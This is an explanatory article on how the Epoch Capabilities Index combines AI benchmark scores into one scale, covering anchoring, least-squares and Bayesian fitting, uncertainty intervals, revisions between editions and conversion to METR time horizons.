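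An error in B's scores also affects C. Suppose some of test 1's questions were in B's training data, and B scored 95% instead of 88%. B's estimated capability would then be 3, test 2's estimated difficulty would be 4, and C's estimated capability would be 5. C's estimate would rise by one unit even though its own score was accurate. The estimates for any later models and tests connected through C would rise by the same amount.

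The direction of the error depends on which score is too high. If B's score on test 2 were 50% instead of 27%, test 2 would look easier, with a difficulty of 2, and C would fall to 3. So contamination can make later progress look larger if it affects an old test, or smaller if it raises a linking model's score on a new test. In a real fit, many models connect most tests, so a single bad score does much less damage, but the extra links don't help if most of them have the same bias.

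Three mathematics tests show how this works in practice. Epoch AI published the data for an edition of the ECI that covered 147 models, the latest from September 2025. These are some of the scores:

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| LLaMA-65B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
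| GPT-4.5 | 136 | – | 38% | – |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K separates the models of early 2023, the mock AIME does so from around GPT-4, and FrontierMath from about the level of o3-mini. But the direct link between GSM8K and the mock AIME is weak. Only five models in this edition have scores on both, and all five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock AIME. To connect the two, the scale probably depends much more on models with scores on other benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

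### Choosing the zero and the unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score, because only the difference between them enters the equation. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore can't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. Whoever fits the scale has to choose both, much as the makers of the Celsius scale did with the freezing and boiling points of water. A model or benchmark used to set them is called an anchor.

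Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande, giving it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The estimates changed only slightly when they used other benchmarks as the anchor. The ECI is anchored to two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale's zero is arbitrary, ratios between scores have no meaning, so these scores do not imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

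The two anchor models also provide a conversion between the scales. In the 2025 paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) has 2.65. A difference of 0.84 capability units thus corresponds to 20 ECI points, which makes one unit worth about 24 points:

$$\text{ECI} \approx 130 + 23.8\,(C - 1.81)$$

This formula puts the original GPT-4 at 125.0 and o3 (high) at 146.7, while Epoch AI had them at 125.7 and 144.3. The conversion is approximate because the fits used different data. (In Epoch AI's table, the "medium" version of GPT-5 has exactly 150 and the "high" version has 149.6.) The paper's estimate of 0.55 capability units per year equals about 13 ECI points per year. At that rate, record-setting models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about a year and on WeirdML in a little over two and a half years.

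### The 2025 fit

Ho and colleagues used least squares to fit 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. This method finds the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The anchor fixes two of the values, which leaves 253 to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each unknown. The program starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1, and usually finishes within a few seconds.

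They also added regularization, a penalty that grows with the square of the estimated values. Without it, the estimates can become absurd where data are scarce. For example, if a model scored 100% on every test it took, raising its estimated capability would always improve the fit, so no best estimate would exist. The penalty prevents this, but it also pulls extreme estimates toward zero. It may also be one reason the choice of anchor makes a small difference, since the size of a squared value depends on the scale's zero and unit.

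Least squares gives a miss of five percentage points the same weight whether the predicted score is 50% or 97%, and it assumes all benchmarks are equally reliable. Both limitations matter most for scores near the ends of the S-curve.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Solving the equation for capability shows what a single score *s* implies:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Going from 50% to 60% raises the implied capability by 0.41/α, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70/α, about 1.7 times as much. With ARC-AGI's slope, these gains are 1.9 and 3.3 ECI points respectively. The larger gain near the top is partly reasonable, because a model that goes from 98% to 99% has eliminated half of its remaining failures, and those were presumably on the hardest tasks. But the extra percentage point may also come from a single lucky answer.

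In the least-squares fit, this exaggeration matters less than the formula suggests, as long as the model has other scores. The curve is almost flat near 100%, so changing a model's estimated capability hardly changes the predicted score or the fitting error there. On the same benchmark, a score of 50% has roughly 160 times as much weight in the estimate as a score of 98%. A model's estimated capability therefore depends mainly on benchmarks where its score is well away from both 0% and 100%.

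The equation assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but broken questions may limit the maximum to, say, 84%. With ARC-AGI's slope, the equation would place a model that scored 84% only 8 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, even if it had solved every solvable question. A better model would get the same score and the same implied capability. Guessing also raises the minimum score to about 25% on four-option questions, which would place a model only 5 points below the benchmark's difficulty, however weak it is.

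False floors inflate the scores of the weakest models, which are mostly old, so they tend to make progress look slower than it was, as wrong answer keys do. Fitting may partly hide this by giving the benchmark a shallower slope than it really has.

A compiler who knows the floor *g* and the ceiling *c* can correct the score before fitting:

$$s' = \frac{s-g}{c-g}$$

If scores on a four-option test are rescaled so that random guessing (25%) counts as 0% and a true maximum of 95% counts as 100%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%. The floor is easy to calculate from the number of options, but the ceiling is much harder to find without a kind of audit that few benchmarks have had.

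### Why new tests tend to look too hard

Near-zero scores on a new, difficult benchmark are consistent with a wide range of difficulties. If GPT-5, at ECI 150, scored 1% on a new test, the test's implied difficulty would be 172 with ARC-AGI's slope and 207 with WeirdML's. Scores from only the flat bottom of the curve provide little basis for choosing between those slopes.

Ho and colleagues expect the difficulty estimates to err mostly upwards. An estimate that is too low predicts successes that the models did not have, which makes the fit visibly worse, while one that is too high predicts scores of 0.1% instead of 1%, which barely affects the fit. The difficulty becomes clear only when some models solve a good share of the tasks. Until then, claims about how far the hardest benchmarks are beyond current models deserve little confidence, even if the models' capability estimates are sound.

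### The Bayesian fit of November 2026

On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI published a report on a new way of fitting the ECI, according to its *Our latest work*. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) give two reasons for the change: it provides better-justified estimates of uncertainty and makes it possible to compare models directly. The new method keeps the same S-shaped equation but changes how the program handles the gap between predicted and actual scores.

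A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the data are considered. The program combines the prior with the data to produce thousands of draws. Each draw is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Sets that agree well with the scores come up more often. A model's ECI is its average value over all draws, and the spread of those values gives the interval that Epoch AI publishes with it.

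To compare two models, an analyst can count how often one comes out ahead of the other across the draws. This is more reliable than comparing two separate intervals because uncertainty about the difficulty of a benchmark both models took can make both capability estimates too high or too low together, while the gap between them stays fairly certain.

For each score, the new method first calculates the expected value μ from the S-curve. It then assumes that actual scores scatter around μ according to a beta distribution, a family of curves that only allows values between 0 and 1:

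$$\text{score} \sim \text{Beta}\big(\mu\varphi,\ (1-\mu)\varphi\big), \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-4s_b^2}{4s_b^2}$$

Here *s* with the subscript *b* is the noise of the benchmark, meaning the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. Elsewhere on the curve, the standard deviation is

$$2 s_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

so it shrinks towards both ends. If a benchmark's noise is 0.1, scores typically miss by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, but by only 2.8 points when it is 98%. A miss of five points near the top is then strong evidence that something in the estimates is wrong, whereas least squares gave it no more importance than a miss of five points in the middle.

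The program estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so benchmarks whose scores follow the curve closely have more influence on the result. This is presumably what Epoch AI's *FAQ* means by giving more weight to those that "carry the most signal". The weighting is an improvement if the noise comes from small tests or inconsistent harnesses. But a benchmark can also depart from the curve because it accurately measures an unusual skill, and the program treats that departure as random error too. Since the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, a test of something quite different may look noisy and lose influence.

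The priors for capability and difficulty are deliberately uninformative and give equal probability to every value from −50 to 50 on an internal scale. The priors for slope and noise are more useful because the program estimates their typical values from the whole collection of benchmarks. A new benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one unless its scores clearly support a different slope. An extreme slope is therefore less likely to move a model far up the scale, as happened to C in the example. The typical slope is still a guess for the new benchmark, and it will be wrong if harder tests differ systematically from older ones.

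On the internal scale, the difficulties must add up to zero and the slopes must multiply to one, which fixes the zero and the unit without any anchor. Epoch AI then converts each draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

The trade-off between slope, difficulty and capability in the worked example also occurs in the real data. Epoch AI found the three so strongly correlated that the standard sampling procedure needed about 12,000 draws in each of its four runs. Epoch AI now starts with a short trial run to estimate the correlations, and 1,000 draws per run are then normally enough. This saves time but doesn't change the results.

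The new method uses a beta distribution, which can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9% and 0% with 0.1% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends noticeably on this choice. This is plausible, because with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% alone implies a capability 11 ECI points higher than a score of 99% does. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but the beta distribution gives scores near 0% or 100% more influence on the fit than least squares did.

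A perfect score on a small test doesn't justify a figure as high as 99.9%. A model that solves 98% of such problems on average would have a 42% chance of getting all 43 right. The choice of cut-off will probably matter more as the best models reach full marks on more tests, and it affects the newest part of the record most. A method that used the number of right answers and questions would avoid the problem, at least for benchmarks that report simple counts.

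### Similar tests count more than once

Neither method accounts for overlap between benchmarks, so splitting a test in two doubles its weight. Suppose a model scores 88% on a mathematics test and 50% on a programming test, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Ignoring the penalty, the least-squares fit predicts a score of 69% on both tests, the average of the two results, which corresponds to a capability of 0.80. If the mathematics test is split into two halves and the model scores 88% on each, the predicted score rises to 75% and the estimated capability to 1.12.

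The Bayesian method would also understate the uncertainty in the result, because it treats the two halves as separate pieces of evidence.

A skill can be counted more than once even if nobody splits a test, because benchmark developers often cover similar ground. The 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper include four tests of everyday common sense (HellaSwag, PIQA, CommonsenseQA 2 and WinoGrande) but only one set of hacking tasks. A model tested on all four has its common sense counted four times. This probably affects the early years most, since the common-sense tests are among the older ones.

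Ho and colleagues would like to fit results on individual questions, as item response theory normally does. Splitting a benchmark would then not affect the fit, because the questions would stay the same. They used whole-benchmark scores because many publishers release only the average, and a question-level fit would have excluded those benchmarks. In a question-level fit, MMLU's 16,000 questions would also far outweigh a test with a few dozen hard problems unless someone chose weights for them.

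### How well the curve fits

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. Ho and colleagues calculated it for each benchmark, and it averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These are good results for an equation that gives each model a single number, but they are weaker evidence of fit on the newest benchmarks, which have few scores. A high R² is also easier to get when the models differ greatly, since almost any sensible method would predict that GPT-5 beats LLaMA-7B.

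The fit can miss individual benchmark scores by a wide margin. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, LLaMA-65B has an ECI of 111.7 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder has 113.6, but they scored 54% and 84% on GSM8K. The Qwen model came out a year and a half later, and its developer may have trained it much more on similar problems. A single capability value per model can't reproduce a gap like that, which is one reason *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four abilities instead of one.

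Ho and colleagues also checked whether the S-shape itself was right. They replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ \alpha_b(C_m - D_b))\big)$$

The two versions fit the data almost equally well. R² was 0.868 for the clipped line and 0.864 for the S-curve, and typical errors were about 10 percentage points for both. The S-curve did slightly better on AIC, a measure used to choose between statistical models.

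The clipped line and the S-curve fit the scores about equally well, as expected, because a well-placed straight line never differs from the S-curve by more than about 6 percentage points, and the typical error is larger than that. The overall ranking of models doesn't depend much on which curve is used, but the value of small gains near the top does. Going from 98% to 99% is worth a tenth as much as going from 50% to 60% on the clipped line, and 1.7 times as much on the S-curve. We can't tell from the scores which curve is right, so for a model that is close to full marks on most of its tests, the distance to its predecessors depends partly on the choice of curve.

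## Checking the values: error bars, sensitivity tests and revisions

A fitting program returns a capability value for every model, whether the scores behind it are plentiful or scarce. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a table of ECI values with a 90% interval for every model except the two anchors. These are some of its rows:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 | 39.2 |
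| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | none | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | none | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.9 |

Epoch AI estimates recent progress at 14 points a year. At that rate, LLaMA-7B's interval covers 15 months of progress and GPT-5.1's covers about two months.

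### Three kinds of error bar

The error bars in the 2025 paper, the September 2026 table and the current ECI come from three different methods, so their widths are not comparable.

Ho and colleagues set the error bar for a model's capability by measuring how far the value could move from its fitted position before the loss, the total error that the fit minimizes, rose by 5%. If a model has few scores, or scores mostly near 0% or 100%, its value can move far before the loss rises that much, so long bars do mark poorly supported values. But the 5% threshold is arbitrary and doesn't correspond to a chosen probability. If the errors in the scores were independent, a 90% interval in a fit of this size would correspond to a rise of only about 0.25%, so the paper's bars are probably four or five times as wide as 90% intervals would be.

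Epoch AI calculated the September 2026 intervals with a bootstrap. It drew 500 random samples from the original data set, with some entries appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and repeated the fit on each. A 90% interval covers the middle 90% of a model's 500 values and shows how much its value depends on particular results. For some models the interval is very lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has a value of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, while the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash has a value of 135.2 and an interval from 124.3 to 136.9. Each of these values probably depends heavily on one or two scores and changes sharply when a sample omits them.

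Epoch AI's current intervals come from the Bayesian fit it introduced in November 2026 and run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the plausible values. If the S-curve, the noise model and the priors are all correct, a model's true value has a 90% chance of lying inside its interval. Bootstrap intervals don't need an assumption about how scores scatter around the curve, but the Bayesian method should give a wider interval to a model whose scores come mainly from noisy benchmarks.

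With any of these methods, scores near the flat ends of the S-curve give the least precise values. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath Tier 4. In that model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The exact figures depend on the post's simplifications.

### Why intervals widen away from the anchors

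The two anchors have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their values, but any error in the distance between them shows up in the other models' values instead. If *C* is capability on the program's internal scale, the conversion for model *m* is

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \cdot \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Suppose a refit puts the two anchors 5% further apart on the internal scale but leaves every other model at the same distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale. The further one of those other models is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more its value changes. A model at 140 falls by half a point and a model at 170 by 1.9 points, while LLaMA-7B, at 96, rises by 1.6.

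Models far from the anchors also tend to have weaker links to them. LLaMA-7B and GPT-5, for example, are compared mostly through models of intermediate ability, and each link adds some error. Both effects probably contribute to the 39-point interval for StableLM, a small 2023 model that is 76 points below the nearest anchor.

Because the intervals are relative to the anchors, readers can compare a model with an anchor using only the model's interval. The upper end of GPT-4's interval is almost exactly 130, the value assigned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so GPT-4 scored higher in about one in twenty refits, even though Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15 months after GPT-4 came out.

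Comparing two other models requires the individual refits or draws, because the errors in their values tend to be correlated. GPT-5.5 Pro is 0.65 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, and their intervals nearly coincide. GPT-5.5 Pro would have about a 60% chance of being the more capable model if the two errors were independent, and about a 79% chance if their correlation were 0.9. The published intervals would be the same in both cases.

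### Errors that no interval includes

All these methods start from the same table of scores, so none can reveal an error that affects the whole table. If better harnesses had raised the newest models' scores on every benchmark by the equivalent of 3 ECI points, all 500 refits would include those 3 points and the intervals would be no wider. Adding more benchmarks with the same problem would narrow the intervals, but the estimate would still be 3 points too high.

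Finding such an error takes evidence from outside the benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which had the highest ECI values. This doesn't show that those values are too high, because no ECI value implies that a model can do an employee's job. Repeating the same tasks with several generations of models would be more informative, because it would show whether large gains in ECI go with large gains at work.

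### Refitting with different choices

An analyst can also change one decision at a time and see how much the result changes. Ho and colleagues repeated their fit 100 times on random selections of the benchmarks. The median rate of progress was 0.54 capability units per year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The middle 95% of the results ran from 0.43 to 0.64, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points per year.

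The range from the 100 refits shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks. The paper's 95% confidence interval for its main estimate, 0.45 to 0.67, reflects only how far the record-setting models scatter around a straight line, and is calculated as if their capability values were exact. If the two sources of error are independent, an interval that includes both would run from about 0.40 to 0.70.

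Some of the variation between refits may come from the unit. In the paper, one benchmark fixes the size of a capability unit, so removing other benchmarks can stretch or shrink the whole scale relative to it. Slopes of 0.43 and 0.64 in two refits might then describe similar progress in different units. Ho and colleagues also recorded the total range of capabilities in each refit, which helps to check for this. Another option is to divide the rate by the gap between two well-known models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, since stretching the scale changes both by the same proportion.

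The other tests had smaller effects. Switching the anchor benchmark barely changed the values, and lowering the minimum number of scores per model mainly added outliers, so the results don't seem to depend much on either setting.

### The test for tuned benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had ever published a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks they classified, 26 qualified. If developers tune their models to the tests they report, those models should look more capable on these tests than on the others.

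The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so the researchers used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had the most scores. They fitted the scale to each group separately and compared each model's two values. Separate fits have no common zero or unit, so one benchmark had to be in both groups to serve as the anchor. They repeated the procedure with different anchors and averaged the results. (The paper mentions 19 benchmarks but 20 anchors, and doesn't explain the discrepancy.)

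On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 ECI points. To see whether chance could produce a gap this large, the researchers randomly split the benchmarks into two equal groups, 100 times for each anchor. The p-value is the share of random splits that gave a gap at least as large as the real one. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so the gap was not statistically significant.

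Ho and colleagues describe 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress, or two months. At their main rate of 0.55 units per year, 0.12 units is 0.22 years of progress, or a little over two and a half months. A sixth of a year fits the faster rate of 0.69 units per year that they found for the period after April 2024.

The test doesn't rule out tuning, because with so few benchmarks, random divisions often produce sizeable gaps and only a large effect would stand out. If those random gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, the real gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or more than four months of progress, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

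The two groups also only roughly match tuned and untuned benchmarks. A single published score puts a benchmark in the first group, even if no developer trained for it. And a company that trains a model on thousands of programming problems will probably raise its scores on unreported programming tests too. Both problems tend to make the measured gap smaller than the effect of tuning. But developers may also choose to publish scores on tests that suit their models, in which case some of the 0.12 units would come from selection rather than tuning.

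Because of the equation for the scores, the test also cannot detect tuning that helps every model equally. If tuning raised every model's scores on the reported benchmarks by the equivalent of 0.3 capability units, the program would estimate that those benchmarks were 0.3 units easier and leave the models' capabilities unchanged. Uniform tuning does not affect the trend, but tuning that has increased over time would steepen it, and an average over all models is a poor way to detect that. A better test would compare the rate of progress in the two fits. If capability rose faster on the reported benchmarks than on similar unreported ones, increasing tuning would be a likely explanation.

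### Why past values change

An old model's ECI value can change even if nobody tests that model again. Epoch AI explains that it fits all the data jointly, so new results can shift the old model's value, for instance by changing the estimated difficulty of a benchmark the model was tested on.

The following table compares the September 2026 values with those in an earlier edition of the ECI, whose latest models were from September 2025.

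| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 109.7 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 113.6 | 112.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | fixed |

GPT-4's value hardly moved, but o3's rose by 2.8 points. This roughly halved the gap between o3 and GPT-5, from 5.7 points to 2.9, so estimated progress between April and August 2025 is about twice as high in the earlier edition. The old value for o3 is also below its new 90% interval, which starts at 145.3. An interval describes the uncertainty within one edition, so a later revision can move a value outside it.

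Part of this change probably comes from a different definition of a model. The earlier edition listed o3 at its "high" thinking level, and Epoch AI originally set GPT-5 at its "medium" level to 150. The September 2026 table has one entry per model and sets GPT-5 as a whole to 150. Redefining an anchor can rescale the entire series. If GPT-5's new entry had scored one point higher than the old one on the old scale, Epoch AI would have had to compress 21 old points into 20, and a 40-point gain elsewhere would have become 38.1.

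The 2025 paper has a cleaner example, in which only the data changed. When Ho and colleagues added about 100 scores from before 2023, GPT-4 rose from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The added scores belonged to other models, but they shrank the gap between these two by 6%, from 1.05 to 0.99 units.

New data probably also explain a small change in autumn 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in Epoch AI's data of September 1. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 162 and the newly added Astra 166. Rounding accounts for part of the difference. Both Sol scores predate the Bayesian method.

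Editions also differ in coverage. Ho and colleagues used data up to November 17, 2025, one day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the paper's edition omits it. In the September 2026 table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, above every earlier model.

The switch to the Bayesian method in November 2026 could change every value except those of the anchors, even without any new scores. If a model's plausible values have a long upper tail, as the bootstrap results for Qwen3-Max did, their average will be higher than the single best-fitting value. The values for the strongest and weakest models are the most likely to have changed, because scores close to 0% or 100% now have more influence.

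Comparing Astra's 166 with its value in a later edition would therefore mix the effects of new data and a new method. An analyst can separate them by running the new method on the old data. If *V* is the model's value for a given combination of data and method, the total change is

$$\underbrace{V_{\text{old data, new method}} - V_{\text{old data, old method}}}_{\text{effect of the method}} \;+\; \underbrace{V_{\text{new data, new method}} - V_{\text{old data, new method}}}_{\text{effect of the data}}$$

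The share of a revision attributed to new data and the share attributed to a new method can depend on which change is made first. Running the old method on the new data, as well as the new method on the old data, shows how much the order matters. If the two orders give very different answers, the new method affects the new scores differently from the old ones, perhaps because more of the new scores are close to 100%.

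### Checks before using a series

Someone who plans to base a conclusion on a capability series can find many of these problems with a few inexpensive checks:

- **Save the edition.** Keep the data file, its date, the version of the code and the exact definition of each anchor. Epoch AI provides the data behind its September 2026 analysis as a download, and the code for the 2025 paper is public.
- **Refit without each benchmark in turn.** Record how the conclusion changes, for instance the rate of progress or the gap between two models. The 2025 fit takes only seconds, so doing this for 41 benchmarks takes a few minutes.
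- **Leave out whole subjects.** Dropping one mathematics test may change little if several similar ones remain. The effect of a whole subject can be large: Astra's value is 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering alone, according to Lee.
- **Leave out the scores that developers reported themselves.** If the newest models fall much more than the older ones, selective reporting or favorable test settings may be inflating recent progress.
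- **Compare models within each refit or draw**, not by their separate intervals.
- **Repeat the analysis on an older edition.** Use only the models that appear in both editions, and match their thinking levels where possible. If the conclusion changes by more than its stated interval, that interval is too narrow for the purpose.

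## What a point on the scale means, and whether one number is enough

GPT-5 is 20 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI also says that other things people care about don't necessarily rise in step with the index. The scale doesn't have to be linear to rank models, but it does to measure a rate of progress, which treats every point as the same amount of improvement.

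### What makes the steps equal

Under the equation behind the scale, a given gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark (the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed) by the same factor wherever the model starts. Steps on the scale are equal only in this sense. The factor differs between benchmarks, so ten ECI points multiply the odds by 8.2 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

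Critics object that equal gaps on the scale come from the choice of curve. The scores show which models are better, but an analyst could stretch the scale without changing the models' order and redraw the curves to predict exactly the same scores. For example, if a model at 130 ECI points is set to 1 on a new scale and values double with every 5 ECI points, models at 140 and 150 move to 4 and 16. The second gap is then 12, four times as large as the first.

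The original spacing is simpler than the stretched scale because it gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. That is a reasonable ground for preferring it, but the scores are only a loose test of that choice, since Ho and colleagues' clipped straight line fitted them about as well as the S-curve. Even so, switching to that line would not turn steady progress into explosive growth.

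The choice of tests is probably a bigger problem. If a new model learns one technique that solves 60 similar problems in a set of 300, its score rises by 20 percentage points, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model has improved at mathematics more broadly. Combining dozens of benchmarks should even out some of these distortions, but many benchmarks may share the same one because people design them to distinguish between the models available at the time. Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests across school years, because the same pupils' progress can seem to speed up or level off with age, depending on the method.

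A straight trend in ECI is also weaker evidence for the scale's spacing than it looks. One critic calculated that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. A chart of ranks would therefore look much the same, even though how fast ranks rise depends on how often companies release models.

### A straight line and an exponential

Progress across the same three models looks very different in ECI points than in METR's time horizon. The ECI values, including Epoch AI's value for o1, are from September 2026, and the time horizons are from Lee's list.

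| Model | ECI | Gain in ECI | Time horizon | Gain in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 40 minutes | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 3 hours | 140 |

The gain from GPT-4 to o1 is more than twice the gain from o1 to GPT-5 when measured in ECI, but when measured in minutes, the second gain is almost four times the first.

The two series are compatible because ECI rises roughly with the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI finds that record-setting models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At 5 points per doubling, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. The same progress looks steady on a chart of ECI and runaway on a chart of time horizons because the vertical axes measure different quantities.

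METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If ability were proportional to minutes, that single update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. A logarithmic scale avoids this odd result. It also suits the way people's task times vary, because a task often takes several times as long when it is somewhat harder or the person doing it is somewhat less able. Minutes may still be the better unit for some economic questions, since employers pay for labor by the hour.

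### Which uses survive a change of spacing

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability of 3 means, but say that many applications don't require an intuitive interpretation. This is true of predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI converts ECI values into expected scores on GSM8K, the mock AIME and FrontierMath, and these predictions would stay the same if the scale were stretched and the curves redrawn to match.

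Epoch AI's curves predict the average benchmark score of models at each ECI value. In its 2025 data, nine entries with an ECI between 139 and 140.5 scored between 53% and 78% on the mock AIME. The 90% bands around the curves are for the average score, so individual models can fall outside them.

Comparing the training compute of two equally capable models doesn't depend on the scale's spacing, because stretching the scale moves both models to the same new value. Time lags don't depend on it either. If one company reaches ECI 140 nine months after another, the lag is still nine months on any scale that preserves the order. But Ho and colleagues' main estimate of algorithmic progress does depend on the spacing, because it assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Comparing models at the same value also assumes that they are equally capable, which is doubtful if one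 is better at programming and the other at mathematics.

The reply is weakest for trends. Epoch AI treats a change in the slope of the ECI as a sign of faster or slower progress, which requires a point to represent the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. Stretching the scale smoothly would turn a straight line into a gentle curve, so it couldn't easily explain a sharp bend at one date, but a change in the tests could.

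### Converting capability into task length

Ho and colleagues suggest judging distances on the scale against the gap between two familiar models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 (high) are 1.05 capability units apart, and o1-mini (high), at 2.16, is about halfway between them. This helps only readers who know both models, and their impressions may also reflect price and speed, which the scale leaves out. The comparison also does not show which tasks a model two such gaps beyond GPT-5 could do.

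In the fit that includes older data, GPT-4 is 0.61 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 is 0.99 units above GPT-4, yet many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later gain less noticeable, or that the values for early models may be unreliable because they are based on few scores.

The other approach is to convert capability into METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues took the models that appear in both data sets, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on a random 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). With the horizon *h* in minutes, the result is

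$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

GPT-5 (high) has a capability of 2.65, so the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, which gives a horizon of 181 minutes. The formula gives 46 minutes for o1 (high) and 3.8 minutes for GPT-4. All three are close to the horizons on Lee's list, though these models may have been among those used to fit the line.

One capability unit multiplies the horizon by 40, and a doubling takes about 0.19 units, or 4.5 ECI points. At the paper's main rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.1 months. (The paper's text says around 5 months, but its own footnote works out about 4.)

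METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks in the fit, so the agreement doesn't come from fitting to them. Capability also predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median was 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average horizon for every held-out model. This is surprising for a software benchmark and may be due to small samples.

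The long time span probably accounts for some of the 0.85. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two measures of them. A harder test would be to fit the line to models released before a certain date and use it to predict the horizons of later ones. A random split is easier because the line has usually been fitted to models on both sides of each held-out one.

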